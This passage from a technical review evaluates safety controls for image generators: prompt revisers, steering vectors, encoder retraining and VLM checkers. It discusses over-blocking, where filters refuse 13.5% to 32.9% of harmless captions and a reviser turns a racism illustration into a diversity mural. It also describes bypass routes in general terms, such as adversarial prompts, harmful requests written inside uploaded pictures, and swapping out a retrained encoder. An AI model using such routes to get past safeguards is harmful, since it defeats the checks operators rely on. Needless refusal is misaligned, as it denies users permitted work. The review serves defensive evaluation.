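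Changes to the generator's training had effects at least as large. With T5-Gemma as the encoder throughout, increasing the share of unsafe training pictures from zero to 9.6% raised the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 26.4%. Fine-tuning the cleanest version on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe pictures raised it to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its images more realistic. On that account, improved image generation can produce the kind of increase that the CISPA team attributes to better understanding.

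Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year. They point out that gains in capability could raise the rate even if developers' safeguards were no weaker, so some older models may have seemed safer because they were less able to produce unsafe images.

### Longer prompts and fake-image detectors

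Language understanding could also make synthetic images harder to recognise. To test this, Leng and colleagues used harmless captions of photographs and had GPT-4o add details to 1,000 of them in two rounds. They had already trained DE-FAKE, a detector of synthetic images, on pictures from all seven generators.

With the original captions, DE-FAKE recognised 93.4% of TokenFlow's images and 98.2% of VILA-U's as synthetic. With the longest prompts, those rates fell to 79.9% and 87.7%, while the rate for SD3.5 Large Turbo stayed near 99.7%. The researchers conclude that unified models use the extra detail to make more realistic images. Alternatively, DE-FAKE may have done worse because it had trained only on images made from ordinary captions. Training DE-FAKE on images from long prompts as well would test this. If the effect persists, it matters for services that lengthen every prompt with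 a reviser.

### Scoring failed images

A safety classifier can label broken images either safe or unsafe. Early in training, the generators in *No Safe Dose* produced pure noise, which the classifier never labelled unsafe. But when the researchers fine-tuned one version for too long, its images degraded into artifacts that the classifier labelled unsafe. Labelling rules can also make weak generators look safer. For example, *InGuard* counts an image as harmless if it is too blurred or obscured to judge.

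Lee and colleagues recognise that a low unsafe rate can come from either good safety training or a failure to follow instructions. To separate the two, they have each model rate the safety of its own output and measure how often it agrees with outside judges. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that produces noise and labels it safe would agree with the outside judges every time.

A better approach is to count refusals and technical failures separately, as Zhu and colleagues do in FVH-Bench. Their prompts ask for images that could help someone cause harm, such as forged records. They rate each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matches the prompt and for how fully it realises the harm. Across 11 generators, the two average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.96, so ranking the generators by harm gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how well they match prompts. This is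 partly unavoidable, since an image that matches a harmful request will usually be harmful.

Comparing generators of similar skill is more informative. Google's original Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored about the same for matching their prompts (4.01 and 4.06), but their harm ratings were 3.93 and 4.56. Poor understanding of the prompts is unlikely to explain that difference.

Safety tests should therefore report two scores. The first is the share of all requests, including those that yield broken images, that produce an unsafe image. It describes what users of the tested system would receive. The second is the share of intact, relevant images that are unsafe, which better indicates what might happen if the operator added a reviser or translator that made prompts easier to follow. When comparing models on the second score, evaluators should use only prompts that all the models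 drew successfully, because failures cluster in certain subjects, as Nano Banana 2's refusals did in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

Matched harmless prompts, like those in the CISPA study, help identify the cause of failures. A model that fails equally often on the harmless and harmful versions of a prompt probably can't handle the wording, while one that fails only on the harmful version may have a working safeguard. If every image fails, as with SD3.5 on the Chinese prompts, the second score would require dividing by zero, so evaluators should report the test as inconclusive.

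## Tests of safety controls placed in the language model

A system that produces broken pictures can look safe, so tests of a safety control need to measure its effect on harmless requests as well as how many unsafe pictures remain. Researchers have tested controls that rewrite the prompt, shift the encoder's vectors or retrain the encoder, often with the generator frozen.

### Rewriting risky prompts

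*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) combines a reviser with a checker. It starts from a limit that applies to any control. If a generator draws one prompt over many random seeds, a share u of the pictures is unsafe, and the operator accepts a share of at most τ, then the control must change at least u − τ of the pictures. For example, if half the pictures are unsafe and the target is 5%, at least 45% of them have to change. If the prompt already meets the target, none have to change, so a good control would leave it alone.

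SPOT tries to do this without changing the generator:

1. The VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which here receives only text, proposes 16 rewrites of the prompt.
2. The same model judges each candidate by choosing between "A" for safe and "B" for unsafe. The unsafety score is û = p_B / (p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two letters.
3. SPOT keeps the candidate with the lowest penalty and can repeat the search from there, for up to three rounds.
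4. The generator draws a picture from the chosen prompt, and a second VLM, SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, scores the picture in the same way.
5. If the picture's score is at most τ, the user receives it. Otherwise SPOT starts again.

The penalty for replacing prompt c with candidate c′ is

J = d(c, c′) + 20·max(0, û(c′) − τ)

where d is the angle between the two prompts' sentence vectors, in radians, and τ is 0.05. Suppose one rewrite stays close to the original, with d = 0.2, but has an unsafety score of 0.15. Its penalty is 0.2 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.2. A looser rewrite with d = 0.9 and a score of 0.04 has a penalty of 0.9, so it wins. The original prompt is also a candidate, with a distance of zero, and it wins whenever its own score is at most 0.05.

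The researchers tested SPOT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, counting a picture as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT cut the share of unsafe pictures from 51% to 4% for CoProV2, a set of harmful prompts, and from 36% to 6% for I2P. Four methods of disguising harmful prompts raised the CoProV2 figure to at most 6%. All three generators are older and use CLIP-type encoders, so the results may not carry over to systems like Qwen-Image.

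The researchers tested language models of different sizes for proposing and scoring rewrites, keeping Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the picture checker the same. The table shows the percentage of unsafe pictures for each size.

| Language model | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 to 70 billion parameters | 6 → 3 | 8 → 5 | 7 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 12 → 2 | 14 → 4 | 14 → 3 |

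Increasing the language model's size to about 7 billion parameters produced most of the improvement. A larger model could write better replacements, score them more accurately, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It does show that the picture checker can't fully make up for a weak reviser. One reason may be that SPOT returns its last picture when it runs out of attempts, even if that picture failed the check. In the standard set-up, this happened for 3.6% of prompts.

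SPOT's low unsafe rates also depend on a very strict standard. The reviser's instructions require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, and put this ahead of the original mood. They list ghosts and haunted settings among the things to replace. The checker must reject a picture unless it is completely sure the picture is safe for toddlers.

In a separate test without rewriting, the checker passed only 4.4% of the pictures for 1,000 CoProV2 prompts. The detectors used for the main results flag about half of such pictures, so SPOT replaces many pictures that those detectors would have accepted.

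The rewrites can also reverse a prompt's meaning. One test prompt described xenophobic graffiti defacing a wall. After an attack method garbled the prompt, SPOT rewrote it as a request for a mural celebrating diversity and unity. That picture would be safe but useless to an editor illustrating an article about racism.

### A readable first filter

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open image system whose reviser also moderates prompts. The reviser identifies unsafe requests and removes the unsafe content before the prompt reaches the generator. The Boogu team calls this "an interpretable first line of content moderation". An operator can compare the rewritten prompt with the original to see what the reviser removed.

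The team compared pictures in pairs to measure the effect of giving the reviser special instructions for particular kinds of prompt, including unsafe ones. The score for each kind was

advantage = (wins + ties) / (losses + ties)

A score above 1 means the special instructions were preferred, and the score for unsafe prompts was below 1. The team attributes this to the sanitised prompts, which produce pictures that match the original request less literally. That is plausible, but a reviser that wrote bad prompts would also score below 1. The comparison measures preference, so it doesn't show how many unsafe pictures the reviser prevented. Measuring that would require counting unsafe pictures with the moderation step on and off.

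The Boogu team also argues that a reviser should leave a prompt essentially unchanged if it is already clear. An unsafe prompt can be clear too, so moderation has to be an exception to this rule. Operators could check for unnecessary changes by logging how often the reviser alters harmless prompts.

### Moving a safety direction between models

A control can also act after the encoder has turned the prompt into vectors. Poppi and colleagues made pictures milder by adding a vector that points from unsafe prompts towards safe ones. They mainly asked whether a vector computed in one language model would work in another model's encoder. If so, researchers could handle the harmful prompts once and reuse the vector for new generators.

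**Finding the direction.** The team used 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safely and one unsafely. They ran the pairs through a source model, such as Llama 3.1-8B, and averaged its last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each prompt. With h_s(x) as that average for prompt x, the safety direction is

v_s = (1/N)·Σ [h_s(safe prompt) − h_s(unsafe prompt)]

where the sum runs over the N pairs. Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to one scene and keeps what the pairs have in common.

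**Mapping it to another encoder.** The numbers in v_s mean nothing to a different encoder, whose vectors may even have a different length. To translate between the two, the team ran about 27,000 harmless texts, taken from Wikipedia and picture captions, through both models. They subtracted each model's average vector and put the results in two matrices, H_s for the source and H_t for the target. One of their methods, ridge regression, finds the matrix W that minimises

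‖W·H_s − H_t‖² + λ·‖W‖²

The first term makes the translated source vectors match the target's vectors for the same texts. The second keeps the entries of W small, which reduces overfitting. No unsafe prompt goes through the target encoder at this stage.

**Setting the length.** The mapping can stretch or shrink a vector, so the team kept only its direction and set the length separately:

v_t = β·‖v_s‖·(W·v_s) / ‖W·v_s‖

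Here β is the median length of the target's centred vectors for harmless texts, divided by the median length of the source's.

**Adding it.** For each token of a new prompt, the system replaces the encoder's vector h with

ĥ = h + α·v_t

The strength α is 0 for the ordinary generator. The main results use α = 5 for Qwen-Image and α = 3 for Z-Image-Turbo, which is more sensitive to the change.

The table shows the percentage of I2P prompts that led to an unsafe picture, and two measures of quality on harmless captions. "Match" is the CLIP similarity between picture and caption (higher is better). FID compares the overall statistics of the generated pictures with those of real ones (lower is better). "Rotation" is an alternative to ridge regression that can turn the source vectors but not stretch them.

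| Vector added | Qwen-Image: unsafe | Match | FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | Match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 0.332 | 31.5 | 30.4 | 0.319 | 31.7 |
| Random | 22.2 | 0.279 | 42.1 | 17.1 | 0.274 | 45.8 |
| From the target's own encoder | 16.3 | 0.318 | 34.6 | 9.1 | 0.288 | 42.1 |
| From Llama, by ridge regression | 17.1 | 0.319 | 33.9 | 10.5 | 0.287 | 42.2 |
| From Llama, by rotation | 8.7 | 0.297 | 43.1 | 0.2 | 0.249 | 73.5 |

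With ridge regression, the direction from Llama worked almost as well as one computed from unsafe prompts in the target's own encoder. On Qwen-Image, it more than halved the share of unsafe outputs but slightly reduced quality.

However, a random vector produced about three-quarters of that reduction on Qwen-Image and two-thirds on Z-Image-Turbo. It also damaged harmless pictures more than the ridge vector did, so part of its apparent safety probably comes from pictures that no longer show what the prompt asked for. The same concern applies to the rotation result on Z-Image-Turbo, where only 0.2% of pictures were unsafe but FID more than doubled.

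Other tests give better evidence that the vector's direction matters. On two FLUX.1 models, a random vector changed the unsafe share by less than three percentage points, while the ridge vector from Llama cut it from about 30% to about 12%. On 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a collection of attacks on image generators, the random vector lowered Qwen-Image's unsafe share from 30.3% to 23.4%, and the ridge vector to 7.5%. The encoder's vectors therefore contain information about harm, and this information affects the picture.

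Larger source models weren't consistently better. In tests on FLUX.1 [schnell], Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters gave similar results. Larger Llama and Mistral models preserved quality better than smaller ones but left more unsafe pictures. Poppi and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread information about safety over more directions, which would make a single average direction weaker.

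The team also computed separate vectors for categories such as violence and hate. On FLUX.1 [schnell], adding only the vectors relevant to each prompt removed more unsafe content with a similar loss of quality. The test took each prompt's category from I2P's labels. A real service would need a classifier to identify the category, and its mistakes would reduce the benefit.

### Retraining the encoder

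*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains an encoder to remove a concept, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or an artist's style, and keeps the generator frozen. SUBTEXT also retrained an encoder, but to add what a prompt implies.

For nudity, they had a language model write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each. A small network, the discriminator, learns to classify each token's vector as coming from an explicit prompt or a harmless one. The encoder then learns to produce vectors for explicit prompts that the discriminator classifies as harmless. If no classifier could distinguish the two sets of vectors, the generator couldn't treat them differently either.

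The discriminator's objective alone could also distort the vectors for harmless prompts. A second term therefore penalises the encoder for moving them away from their original directions:

L = λ_adv·L_adv + λ_pres·L_pres

L_adv is low when explicit prompts pass as harmless, and L_pres is the average of 1 − cos(new vector, original vector) over the tokens of the harmless prompts. The two λ weights balance removing the concept against preserving everything else. Training on the 250 pairs took about five seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the method adds no time to image generation.

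The training has to change the vectors for more than the explicit words, because the encoder's attention spreads information between words. In "a nude woman in a forest", the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry information from "nude". When the researchers aligned only the explicit words, 11.8% of adversarial prompts still produced nudity, compared with 1.1% when they aligned every token.

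The next table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded across three sets of adversarial prompts, as measured with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts.

| Generator | Retrained encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 92.6 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Two CLIP models and T5 | 42.8 | 7.5 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | CLIP and T5, moved from SD3.5 Large | 66.2 | 24.5 |

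The FLUX.1 result involved no further training, so the change evidently carries over between generators that use the same encoders. The remaining 24.5% may also be too high, because NudeNet flagged many pictures of clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. The researchers also ran the safety checker LlavaGuard on the same pictures. On the hardest set of prompts, the success rate after retraining was 48.1% according to NudeNet and 16.5% according to LlavaGuard.

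Removing a concept also affected related ones. When the researchers removed ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face classifier recognised fewer than 1% of the pictures of those ten. Its accuracy on pictures of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

TEA was not tested with a chat model or VLM as the encoder, so its results may not hold for Qwen-Image or FLUX.2. A VLM encoder also accepts pictures, and retraining it on pairs of written prompts might barely change the vectors it computes from a harmful photograph. Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who modify the weights. Someone who has the weights can remove any control that exists only in the encoder by replacing the encoder.

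### Words inside the user's picture

A filter that reads only the typed prompt can miss a request written inside an uploaded picture. The typed prompt might be harmless, such as "complete the task in the picture". In an editing system such as Qwen-Image's, the VLM processes the picture and the typed prompt together, so words on a sign or page in the picture can affect the vectors that reach the generator.

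Chu and colleagues used quiz cards whose questions appeared only in the picture, and their results show that image systems can act on words inside an image. A filter on the typed text would have received the same harmless sentence every time.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tests how ten VLMs respond to harm in pictures and in text. The researchers used 472 harmful requests, presented through different combinations of typed question and picture. The picture showed harmful content in one condition and the text of the harmful request in another. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

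The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for four of the models. The neutral question asked for detailed steps to carry out the activity in the picture.

| VLM | Harmful question, no picture | Harmful question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful words in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
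| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Whether the models refused depended mainly on text and less on harmful images. When the typed question was harmful, most models refused about as often with a harmful picture as with none. When the typed question was neutral, all ten models refused more often if the picture contained the harmful request in words than if it showed a harmful scene. The models evidently treated words in a picture much like typed text.

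The models also rarely refused a harmless, unrelated question that came with a harmful picture. Nine of the ten refused in fewer than 26% of cases. Answering an unrelated question may do no harm, so these low rates aren't necessarily a failure. The neutral question is a better test because a helpful answer to it would explain how to do what the picture shows.

The study measured chat replies, not image generation, so its rates don't show how often an image editor would draw something harmful. The researchers also chose requests that models usually refuse in plain text, so refusal rates on less obviously harmful requests could be lower.

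The results are more relevant to VLMs that work as checkers. A checker that behaves similarly might detect a written request in a picture but miss a harmful photograph that the user wants to extend or make more realistic. Developers should therefore separately test a checker on harmful scenes and harmful words, using a neutral typed prompt in both cases.

### The cost to harmless requests

The most visible drawback of these controls is that they block ordinary requests. Lee and colleagues tested SPOT and several rival controls on 3,000 captions of everyday photographs from the standard COCO collection. Latent Guard, which adds a learned check on top of the text encoder, blocked 13.5% of the captions. GuardT2I, which turns the encoder's vectors back into readable text and checks that text, blocked 32.9%. Quality scores for such systems cover only the pictures they allow, so the scores omit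 the harm to users who receive no picture.

Revisers can also cause a less visible problem by changing prompts that needed no change. SPOT left 97.7% of the captions unchanged, compared with 92.4% for VALOR, 54.9% for IPR and 25.9% for POSI. SPOT's pictures for these captions also scored almost the same as the original generator's for quality and for matching the caption.

COCO captions are an easy test because few of them come close to anything unsafe. A harder and better test would include many harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a horror film poster, a surgical illustration or a picture of a battlefield. SPOT's instructions would remove much of what the user wanted from the poster, so 97.7% is probably close to its best case.

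Steering and retraining do not block requests, but they apply to every request, including harmless ones, so any loss of quality affects all users. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, TEA lowered the CLIP score for harmless captions from 32.25 to 31.13. DES, an earlier method that also retrains the encoder, lowered the score only to 32.12, but attacks still succeeded 24.9% of the time on average, compared with 7.5% for TEA.

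An operator could limit the damage to image quality by adding a steering vector only when a checker flags the prompt. Images for harmless requests would then usually keep their original quality, but the system would again depend on the checker's accuracy.

### Errors shared by the interpreter and the checker

Adding a second language model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The chance that an unsafe request gets past both a reviser and a checker is

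P(both miss) = P(reviser misses) × P(checker misses, given that the reviser missed)

If the reviser and the checker each miss 10% of unsafe requests and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both. If the checker instead misses 60% of the requests that the reviser missed, 6% get past both, and the checker adds much less protection than its overall 10% miss rate suggests.

SPOT uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to revise prompts and SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, a safety-focused relative, to check the resulting pictures. Related models could plausibly share mistakes. If neither has learned that a slang term or symbol is hateful, the first will leave it in the prompt and the second will accept it in the picture. The overlap can be complete in FLUX.2 [dev], where the released code uses the same VLM to encode and filter prompts.

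The SPOT experiments don't measure this overlap. The unsafety scores for 1,000 prompts and for the pictures drawn from them had a correlation of 0.75, but two accurate models would also agree. SPOT's checker examines the finished picture, so it can catch harm that the prompt didn't reveal. The reported unsafe rates come from detectors separate from the Qwen models, so they are more trustworthy than the checker's own scores would be.

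To measure shared errors, researchers could have people label the requests and pictures, then find the cases the reviser missed. They could run the related checker and a checker from another developer on those cases and compare the miss rates. The two checkers should have similar overall accuracy. Otherwise, the unrelated one might miss fewer cases because it is the better model.
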